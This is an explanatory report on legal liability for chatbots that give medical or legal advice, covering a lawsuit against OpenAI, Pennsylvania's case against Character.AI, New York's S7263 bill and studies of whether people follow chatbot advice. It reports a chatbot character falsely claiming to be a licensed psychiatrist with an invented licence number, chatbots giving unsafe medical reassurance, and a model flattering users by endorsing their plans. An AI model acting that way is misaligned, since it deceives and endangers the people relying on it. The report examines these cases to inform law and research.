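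The FDA also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone. A company can promote an app for better sleep or exercise, and can say that a healthy lifestyle may help people live well with a chronic disease if that link is well accepted. It cannot claim that the app diagnoses or treats the disease. Under guidance revised in January 2026, some wearables that estimate blood pressure qualify if their readings are only for wellness. The woman's question falls outside this category because she wants to know whether a prescribed medicine is making her ill.

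### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care". According to Quartz, the service encourages users to upload medical records and ask health questions. Winters fell ill six months before the launch, so he did not use it, but he wants the court to suspend it until independent auditors find it safe.

Under the device rules, the name ChatGPT Health and the invitation to upload records are evidence of a medical purpose that the ordinary chatbot lacked. OpenAI's "support, not replace" wording is evidence against one. The FDA can consider each function of a product separately. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures or preparing questions for an appointment need not involve a diagnosis. But if ChatGPT Health reads a user's records and tells her what is causing her dizziness, the case for calling that function a device is much stronger.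 ArentFox Schiff notes that an FDA committee is still considering whether AI tools for mental health are devices, so even that narrower question is open.

The practice-of-medicine test leads to a similar division, but it depends on what ChatGPT Health tells a particular person rather than what OpenAI intended. A diagnosis could break the state rule even if OpenAI had designed the product only to explain records. Users can also more reasonably expect a personal judgment because the product has access to those records.

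Winters's lawyers cite a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. ArentFox Schiff reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, and that false reassurance in the case descriptions often affected its recommendations. The second result is relevant to Winters, who kept asking whether he could safely stay at home. But the test did not involve real patients, so it did not measure how many would follow a bad recommendation. In May 2026, after the study appeared, OpenAI announced a model that it said had 71% fewer factual problems in health answers.

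### What Winters has to prove

Winters must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in his injury, meaning more than a trivial cause but not necessarily the only one. He has two explanations of how ChatGPT harmed him, and the medical evidence affects them differently.

The first is that ChatGPT's advice to rest caused the clots. Winters's hospital doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he had moved too little. ArentFox Schiff reports that they blamed immobility from following the chatbot's advice, but according to the complaint, they blamed only the immobility. Winters says dizziness already made it hard to move around. The doctors also thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his symptoms at home. If so, he may have had clots before ChatGPT told him to rest.

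That possibility strengthens his second explanation, that ChatGPT delayed his treatment. If small clots were causing the dizziness in June, a hospital scan might have found them weeks before the large ones nearly killed him. OpenAI can answer that an emergency crew examined him on 8 June and found him stable. But the examination was five weeks before the embolism, and the crew did not see him crawling across the floor two days later.

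Winters also has to prove that he relied on the answers. The conversations should help, because they record what he asked, what ChatGPT replied and often what he did next. OpenAI can point out that members of his church urged him to go to hospital and that his wife is a registered nurse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, the company has already said that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" is an oversimplification. If a jury agreed that Winters was partly at fault, California law would reduce his damages by his share of the blame but would not end his claim.

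His reliance on ChatGPT complicates his claim that OpenAI failed to warn him, because he has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. The more his lawyers emphasize that he trusted ChatGPT over his wife and his congregation, the harder it is to believe that a larger notice on the screen would have sent him to hospital. His claim about the product's design avoids this problem because he argues there that features such as memory, flattery and constant offers of further help created that trust.

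### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI's terms may help it less than its public statements suggest. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence claims that a hospital required patients to sign on admission. Its reasons, including the patient's lack of bargaining power, resembled Lord Griffiths's in *Smith v Eric S Bush*. A judge might see less need to protect chatbot users in this way. The terms could still serve as evidence that Winters misused the product. His lawyers reply that OpenAI did not prohibit users from seeking personal medical advice without a professional's involvement until October 2025, after his embolism.

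OpenAI may also argue that product liability does not cover words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The judges contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains dizziness in general, but it is more like the chart when someone types in his blood pressure and acts on the answer.

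A federal judge in Florida took the second view of a different chatbot, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) describes. Her decision came early in that case and does not bind a California court.

In another lawsuit, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker against Winters. His lawyers cite OpenAI's own figure that more than 230 million people a week ask it health questions. Even without knowing about his dizziness, OpenAI could foresee that some of them would act on the answers.

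If Winters wins, the remedy could create new problems. Besides money, he wants OpenAI to make its chatbot refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and automatically end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. When he lay on the floor on 10 June, a refusal would have spared him bad instructions. But if the conversation had simply ended, he would have seen no message on his phone telling him to call an ambulance.

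## Chatbots that claim a licence, and bills that rule out the disclaimer as a defence

Scott Winters's lawsuit is mainly about what ChatGPT told him. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued another company, Character Technologies, over what one of its chatbots claimed to be. Lawmakers can target such claims with a title rule, which forbids anyone without a licence from posing as a professional, even if the advice is good. They can also target the advice itself with a content rule, which forbids anyone without a licence from doing a professional's work, even if they are open about not having one. New York's Senate Bill S7263 started as a broad content rule, but its sponsors later rewrote it as a title rule.

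### "Emilie" and licence number PS306189

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users create characters for other users to talk to. The site has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie" from many results. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

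The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication would help, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's medical regulator. When he asked if it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

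The state relies on the Medical Practice Act, which has been in force for decades. It did not need a new AI statute, as the law firm Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out. The Act forbids anyone but a doctor to practise medicine, to "purport" to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorized to practise it, whether by using a title or otherwise. The state does not have to show that anyone was injured. If it proves a violation, the court must order the company to stop.

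This makes Pennsylvania's case much simpler than Winters's. Winters has to prove that he relied on ChatGPT's answers and that they contributed to his embolism. Pennsylvania is not seeking damages and does not allege that Emilie's advice was dangerous or even wrong. Emilie mentioned depression, as a sensible friend might to someone with those symptoms, but it also invented a licence number.

In June, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported on a test of popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organization Spotlight PA. Characters on five sites besides Character.AI, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. On some sites, the reporter had to create the doctor by writing a description. A user who has invented the doctor is less likely to believe in the licence than one who finds Emilie in search results.

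### The notice that every character is fictional

Character Technologies' defence is that its notices tell users every character is fictional. This is a stronger defence than a notice saying "not medical advice", because the dispute is about who the user thinks is speaking. A television actor who plays a doctor does not hold himself out as one, since viewers know he is acting. The line "You are her patient" also supports the defence, because it reads like the opening of a game.

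But the investigator asked a question about the real world and received a specific, false answer. A user in his place would first get a general notice that the character is fictional, then ask about its licence and get a number that suggests otherwise. The Australian judges in *Westpac* gave little weight to an opening warning that the rest of the call undermined, and a Pennsylvania judge could reason the same way. The company could avoid the contradiction by having any character drop the role when a user asks about its licence and say that it is software and has none.

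The company may also argue that a user created Emilie and that the company never presented itself as a licensed professional. That argument is stronger if the user wrote the credentials into the character's description, and weaker if Character.AI's model generated them during the conversation. The state has not alleged which happened.

A limited search found no ruling in the case by early December 2026. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Moen's survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing their regulatory powers are exempt, so Pennsylvania can probably continue. The company may not own the site for much longer, though. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states are concerned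 that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's accounts. A buyer could also drop a voluntary notice.

### California's AB 489

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing bans on false health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers both the advertising of a system and what the system does in use, and it forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law.

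AB 489 leaves less room to argue about whether a company "holds forth" through its software. If Emilie told a Californian that it was a licensed psychiatrist, the company that deployed it would be responsible. The law covers only health care, so it does not apply to a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer. It also does not apply to a chatbot that diagnoses someone without implying that it, or anyone behind it, has a licence. California's older ban on unlicensed diagnosis might apply to that chatbot, as Winters argues.

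### S7263, clause by clause

New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. The original text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), makes the "proprietor" of a chatbot liable, meaning anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" it. It exempts developers that license their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, but a hospital that licensed OpenAI's model for its own chatbot would be liable for that chatbot. The definition includes government bodies, so a court that offered tenants a chatbot could have been sued over the chatbot's answers.

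The main clause forbids a proprietor to let its chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would break New York's licensing laws if a natural person did it. Those laws make it a crime to practise certain professions, or use their titles, without a licence. The original bill therefore already contained a rule on titles, but its rule on content covered far more. The professions include medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, engineering and architecture, and a separate clause covers law. Accountants and investment advisers are not on the list, so the bill would have made little difference to the 58-year-old man who asked what to do with his $60,000.

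The comparison with a natural person narrows the bill more than it may seem to. The first Assembly version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), also banned "any medical or psychological advice" without that comparison. Under that wording, a chatbot could not have told someone to rest a sprained ankle, which any person may do.

Under the next clause, a proprietor cannot escape liability just by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, but must still display that notice in type at least as large as the largest other text on the website. The clause does not mention the more common disclaimer that an answer is information and not advice, but that disclaimer would probably fail too. A person without a law licence cannot make it lawful to draft someone's court papers by labelling them "information", and the bill would hold the chatbot's proprietor to the same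 standard. Texas took the opposite approach in 1999 and made legal software lawful as long as it carried the required label.

Finally, anyone, not just users, could sue for "actual damages", and could also recover lawyers' fees if the violation was willful. An insurer such as Nippon Life might have tried to use this right to recover its legal fees.

### The rewrite of May 2026

Lawmakers replaced the content rule in May 2026, as shown in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), an amended version of the companion bill. The Senate adopted a similar amendment on 26 May. Under the New York State Senate's version, an "operator" must not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. A notice that the user is talking to a chatbot would still be no defence. But private individuals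 could no longer sue, and only the state's attorney general could act, seeking penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The Senate's version also protects an operator if the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing" its terms of service or safeguards. This is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into playing a doctor and then complains. But the exception does not require the person deceived to be the one who broke the rules. If a site's terms forbid medical characters and a user creates Emilie anyway, the operator could blame that user for what Emilie tells thousands of others. The terms of service would then give the company much the same protection that the previous clause says a notice cannot give.

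Neither version became law in the 2026 session. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 5 June and lists no vote by the full chamber. The Assembly's version was awaiting a vote. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that lawmakers adjourned that week and does not include S7263 among the AI bills they passed. The two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

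New York did enact a law on how companion chatbots behave with children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October and that it takes effect on 1 January. One provision forbids a companion chatbot from suggesting to anyone under 18 that it is a real person with emotions. The law does not restrict any profession's work to licensed people.

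### Narrower laws on therapy chatbots

Other states have enacted rules for mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though their laws do not all use the same test.

Nevada's AB 406, passed in 2025, comes closest to the original S7263. It bans AI systems specifically programmed to do what would count as practising mental health care if a human did it. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that answers a question about panic attacks. The law also has a title rule, which forbids providers from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Also in 2025, Illinois reserved therapy, including therapy offered through AI, for licensed professionals. Tennessee's SB 1580 is a title rule that forbids companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental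 health professional.

A limited search found no state that has enacted the original S7263's rule for such a wide range of professions.

### Three answers under four laws

Suppose a chatbot has three conversations. In the first, it tells a New York tenant that people generally have ten days to respond to an eviction case over unpaid rent. In the second, it takes another tenant's details and fills in the court form for her response. In the third, it tells a user with depression that it is a licensed psychiatrist. The table shows how each law would probably apply if each conversation took place in that law's state.

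| Law | Tenancy deadline | Completed court form | "I am a psychiatrist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden, if the company is "holding forth" |
| California's AB 489 | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
| S7263 as introduced | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| S7263 as amended | Allowed | Allowed, unless the chatbot poses as a lawyer | Forbidden, if the operator knowingly permits it |

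The deadline for a tenant's response is general information. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, partly because it was for the public rather than a particular client. But a tenant is likely to ask a more personal question, such as "They gave me the papers on Monday, so when is my response due?" To answer, the chatbot has to apply the rule to her case and may need to ask how she received the papers. It is unclear at what point the original bill would have made that answer unlawful, though the correct date is what she most needs from the conversation.

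Filling in the whole form is easier to classify, because it goes further than the advice Upsolve's volunteers wanted to give, which New York already treats as unauthorized practice of law. The original S7263 would probably have banned a chatbot from doing this, however accurately. The amended bill would allow it, even if the chatbot ticked the wrong box and the tenant lost her home as a result.

The psychiatrist is the only one of the three that all four laws are likely to cover, but the user's remedies would differ from law to law. The original S7263 would have let her sue if she suffered a loss. Pennsylvania's lawsuit, if it succeeds, would stop the claim to a licence but pay her nothing.

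### The dispute over S7263

*New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, identifies three uncertainties in the original bill: what makes a response "substantive", when it amounts to the "practice" of a profession, and who counts as the "proprietor" when several companies are involved in a chatbot. Yolin also notes that people could sue without waiting for a state regulator. This makes the uncertainty more expensive, because a regulator can ignore a trivial violation but a company has to respond to every lawsuit.

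The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but shared some of these concerns. The committee thought that covering so many professions at once would make compliance uncertain and could deter legitimate uses of AI. It suggested starting with the professions where mistakes most directly affect health, safety or constitutional rights. It also proposed dropping the rule on the notice's size, which it thought was impractical and might conflict with accessibility standards.

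Gonzalez mainly argues that the bill treats chatbots like people. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she compares a chatbot that invents a medical licence to a person who impersonates a doctor and makes someone ill with bad advice. The person would be criminally liable, and she thinks the same standard should apply to AI. This partly answers the complaint about vagueness, since courts have long had to decide what counts as practising medicine or law. But her example involves a false licence, so it fits the amended bill much better than the original, which would also have covered a chatbot that never claimed to have one.

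Title rules can also be hard to interpret. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that New York's new law on children's chatbots leaves several categories undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A claim to hold a licence is clearer than most of what that law forbids, because anyone can check a licence number.

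Free speech is a bigger problem for the content rule. Even under intermediate scrutiny, which the Second Circuit chose in *Upsolve*, the state would have to justify a bill that, as introduced, applied to advice that was correct and free of charge in more than a dozen fields. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage of the case that Character.AI's output was speech. Moen reports that the family settled and dropped the case in October 2026, so the judge never returned to the question.

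A ban on falsely claiming a licence is easier to defend. The US Supreme Court has protected some lies, including a man's false claim to have won a military medal, but several justices distinguished that lie from fraud and from impersonating an official. But such a ban could block fiction, such as a novelist rehearsing a scene with an imaginary psychiatrist or a student practising an interview with one. The amended S7263 would probably allow both, because it forbids only impersonation that would be illegal if a person did it, and acting is not illegal.

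The remaining objection is that people who cannot afford a professional would lose help. Basing the right to sue on actual damages offers some protection against this, since a tenant whose form is correct has no loss to claim. But the company cannot know in advance which forms will contain mistakes, and it earns little or nothing from each one, so it might well refuse them all. Some supporters of the bill may not see that as a drawback. Yolin quotes the bill's stated purpose of ensuring that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals". That purpose makes sense if the alternative to a chatbot is a human professional, but many tenants facing eviction have no lawyer.

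The amended bill would let the chatbot complete the tenant's form, but it would not help a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor. Even a patient deceived by a chatbot's false claim to hold a licence could not sue under the bill, and would have to rely on the attorney general to take up the case.

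## Two trials of what people do with chatbot advice

Whether a chatbot should fill in a tenant's form or name a patient's illness depends partly on what people do with its answers. Two randomized trials have looked at this. In one, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, most participants said they had followed a chatbot's advice on a personal problem. In the other, from Oxford, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario did no better than people who used other sources, although the same models nearly always identified the illness when tested alone.

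### The AI Security Institute trial

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed its advice, and about 95% responded.

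The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, one group for each combination of three settings with two versions each (a 2×2×2 design). The ninth, a control group, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

| Setting | The two versions | Effect on reported following |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe, or detailed instructions on best practice | None detected |
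| Actionability | Any kind of advice, or specific steps | None detected |
| Personal information | Little beyond the problem itself, or also the user's demographic details and questionnaire answers | Rose from 73.6% to 77.7% |

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people reported following the advice, against 59.5% in the control group.

Personalization had a small effect, and the lower end of the estimate was barely above zero. The chatbot did not give more advice when it had more information about someone, so the amount of advice probably doesn't explain the effect. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the personalized advice suited people's situations better.

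The detailed safety instructions told the model to give only evidence-based advice, check for reasons the advice might harm this user, and refer the user to an expert when necessary. The model gave slightly less advice under these instructions, but people were no less likely to report following it. This comparison cannot show that safety instructions are useless, because even the brief version told the model to keep the user safe. A separate filter also checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Only 0.09% of the model's replies were potentially harmful, so the instructions had little to prevent, and the trial could not test whether people would have followed dangerous advice.

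### What a "yes" at follow-up means

The control group's 59.5% is surprisingly high. One reason is that the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, about two for every five replies, so people had something to follow. Trying a new board game is also easier than confronting a manager. But some participants may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and nobody checked what participants had done.

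Every group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how many people would have done the same things without one. If someone already planned to take up running and GPT-4o encouraged her, she could truthfully say that she had followed its advice, even though it might not have influenced her at all.

Following advice is also not the same as over-relying on it. The instructions for actionable advice listed "reaching out to others or professionals" as a good example. A participant who booked a doctor's appointment because the chatbot recommended it would therefore count as having followed its advice, even though most disclaimers recommend the same thing.

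The researchers gave everyone, including the control group, the same warning to treat the advice with caution, so the trial cannot show whether the warning had any effect. Without the warning, the figure for the advice groups might have been 76% or 90%. Measuring the warning's effect would require an experiment that varies it.

### Serious problems and high-stakes advice

Luettgau and colleagues looked at whether people are more careful with a chatbot's advice when more is at stake. They measured the severity of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with an AI model's rating of the transcript. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely to follow it on the most severe ones. Even so, 62% of those who rated the severity of their own problem "very high" said they had followed the advice.

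An AI model also rated the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to carry out. These stakes made no detectable difference to whether people followed the advice. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with "high" or "very high" stakes.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that developers need to build strong safeguards because users do not rely less on a chatbot when the stakes rise. The finding is only a correlation, since nobody can ethically assign people to severe problems at random. It also doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. A man with chest pain should be more willing to follow advice to get it checked than advice about his bedtime. Ideally, people would respond to the quality of the advice, which the trial did not measure. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea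 that a general warning is enough because users will remember it when it matters.

Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had lower well-being than the control group, which had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up there was no difference. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of control participants who followed suggestions about hobbies.

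### The Oxford trial

The Oxford researchers set a harder test, with right and wrong answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios, in which they had to identify what might be wrong and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

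Working alone, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group.

In identifying conditions, people scored at least 60 percentage points lower than the model they were using, so most of the problem lay in the conversation. In choosing a course of action, they scored about 12 points or more below the model, but a user who copied the model's recommendation perfectly would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. The course of action matters more to a patient than the name of the illness.

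### How a right answer gets lost

The trial attributes the failures to the interaction between users and models. A model tested alone was given the scenario, whereas participants had to decide what to type. People without medical training may not know which symptom is decisive and may leave it out. The model can then give a sensible answer to an incomplete description. Even if it mentions the right condition, it may list others too, and the user still lacks the medical knowledge to choose between them.

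The usual substitutes for testing real people, medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients, did not predict these failures. The models already did well on the exam questions. Simulated patients may describe symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises a related problem with the test that Scott Winters's lawyers cited, in which ChatGPT Health often underestimated the urgency of emergencies. The paper tests six leading models on the same cases in four formats, including the original structured prompt and a version in a patient's own words, with the same information in each. It argues that the format affects the measured failure rate, and that whoever wrote the prompt had already done "the cognitive work of triage". A real patient has to do that work herself. Such a test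 could therefore make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

If much of the loss occurs in conversation, a better-designed conversation should recover some of it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 802 US adults in Google's health app. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions. Others talked to an agent, built on the same model, that asked about their symptoms and history, helped them list questions for their doctor in order of importance, and wrote a summary. Patients rated the agent higher, as did clinicians who did not know which system they were judging. The researchers work for Google, and they did not measure whether anyone's treatment improved. But since both systems used the same model, the difference must have come from how the agent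 ran the conversation.

The Oxford trial also has limits. Its participants were not ill, so they could not feel whether a pain was getting worse, and nothing bad would happen to them if they chose wrongly. The models it tested are also old now. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but the trial is a good reason not to assume so from their exam scores.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

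Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people notice when an AI's medical answer is wrong. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 44% of the answers as having low accuracy.

Three experiments each had about 100 participants. In one, 96 people imagined that they were the patient and rated a mixture of answers without knowing who or what had written each one.

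| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. In another of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, about what chance would produce.

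The comparison with doctors is less damning than it looks because the doctors' answers were hurried forum posts, one of which began "2 difficulties with: this question", and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. It is more worrying that participants said they were almost as willing to follow inaccurate AI answers as accurate ones. But the "low accuracy" answers included some that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of them were dangerous. Participants were also rating single answers to other people's questions, and saying they would follow advice is weaker evidence than reporting that they had followed it.

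### Acting on the wrong thing

The AI Security Institute's trial makes chatbots look very influential, and the Oxford trial makes them look nearly useless. The results are compatible because Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people acted on what they took from a conversation, while the Oxford researchers measured whether what people took from it was correct.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman with the new blood-pressure tablet tells a chatbot only that she feels dizzy when she stands up. It lists dehydration, an inner-ear problem and medication side effects as possible causes, and advises her to rest, drink more water and see a doctor if the dizziness continues. Her sister once had an inner-ear problem, so she decides that is the cause and rests until the dizziness passes. If a researcher asked her two weeks later, she would say she had followed the advice, but the Oxford researchers would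 record that she had failed to identify the condition.

This is hard to call over-reliance, since the chatbot mentioned the right cause and she overlooked it. A notice that the answer is not medical advice would not have helped her, but being asked whether she had started any new medicines probably would have.

Multiplying the two trials' figures would not give a reliable estimate of how many people act on wrong medical advice, because the trials differed too much. Luettgau and colleagues studied mostly everyday problems and filtered the replies, while the Oxford participants worked on scenarios and never had to act on their conclusions.

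### Pension choices and donations

Other experiments have recorded what people chose instead of asking them later. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products in spring 2024. All belonged to workplace pension plans in which they bore the investment risk, and a bonus depended on how their portfolio performed. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own.

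About 81% of participants made changes, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. That is about 77% of all participants, close to the 75.6% who reported following GPT-4o's advice in the British trial. But those who revised moved only about halfway to the recommendation, which a yes-or-no question about following advice would not have shown.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much the advice changed people's choices. They placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The two groups' averages were about 0.37 apart. The gap would have been 1 if everyone had copied the AI and 0 if everyone had ignored it. Because chance decided who saw which recommendation, the advice must have caused the gap. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

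People who saw the aggressive portfolio took more risk, but their returns relative to that risk were not detectably better. The two recommendations came from different OpenAI models given identical information. On this evidence, the 58-year-old man with $60,000 might take more or less risk with his retirement savings depending on which model he asked.

A November 2026 experiment with a newer model found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking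 to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The content of the conversations helps explain this. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average. It also endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who hear that their plan is good have little reason to change it. Many of them might still have said, if asked, that they followed the advice, which is another reason to be careful with self-reports.

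The two experiments used different models and also involved different kinds of decisions. A pension saver choosing among eleven products may have no firm opinion, while most people have some idea of how generous they want to be. The pension recommendation was also fixed, so the AI could not adapt it to please the saver.

### Memory and repeated use

Many people now use chatbots that remember earlier conversations and so have far more information about them than GPT-4o had about the British participants. Luettgau and colleagues think personalization could therefore have a larger effect in ordinary use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, found only limited support for this in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered previous sessions, another's had a profile based on a long survey,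 and the control group's had neither.

After the first session, both personalized groups were less receptive to the advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no stored information about users. Its instructions on how to personalize may have put people off instead. Receptiveness then rose with each session in all three groups, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than the information the chatbot had, although the rise was fastest in the survey group.

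On the last day, participants had to find new uses for a household object, and an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. This is reassuring, but an impossible use for a household object is easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis.

Regular use may also make people less willing to ask another person for advice when a chatbot suggests it. After five days, participants who had talked to the control or memory chatbot were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been before. The survey group showed no such decline with friends and experts. Every group used a chatbot, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships could explain some of the change. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful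 and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who talked to a flattering AI had a weaker preference for asking close friends and family over AI than those who talked to a neutral one. The difference was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

The personal details that may make a chatbot's advice more persuasive can also be needed to make it safe, so a chatbot that knew nothing about its users would not solve the problem. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated about one in five of these conversations as high-risk. The share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the judge also had what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Fitness advice, for example, looked safe until the user's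 medical conditions were taken into account.

The high-risk rate rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder questions to the newer models, and longer conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk because the researchers scored each conversation by its riskiest reply, so the rise need not mean that the models got worse. No clinician checked the ratings, and the histories do not show what users did next.

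The one-in-five figure is not comparable to the 0.09% of replies that Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful. It is a share of whole conversations rather than single replies, and the judges used different standards. Many of the donated conversations also concerned symptoms and treatments, which carried the most risk.

### Doctor's visits after using AI

A survey offers some evidence of what people do outside experiments. KFF (2026), a health policy organization, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. 16% of all adults had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem. Among those who asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider about it, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health.

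The people who did not follow up may not have needed to, though some could not afford to. Among those who used AI for health, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. A referral to a doctor does little for people who use a chatbot for this reason.

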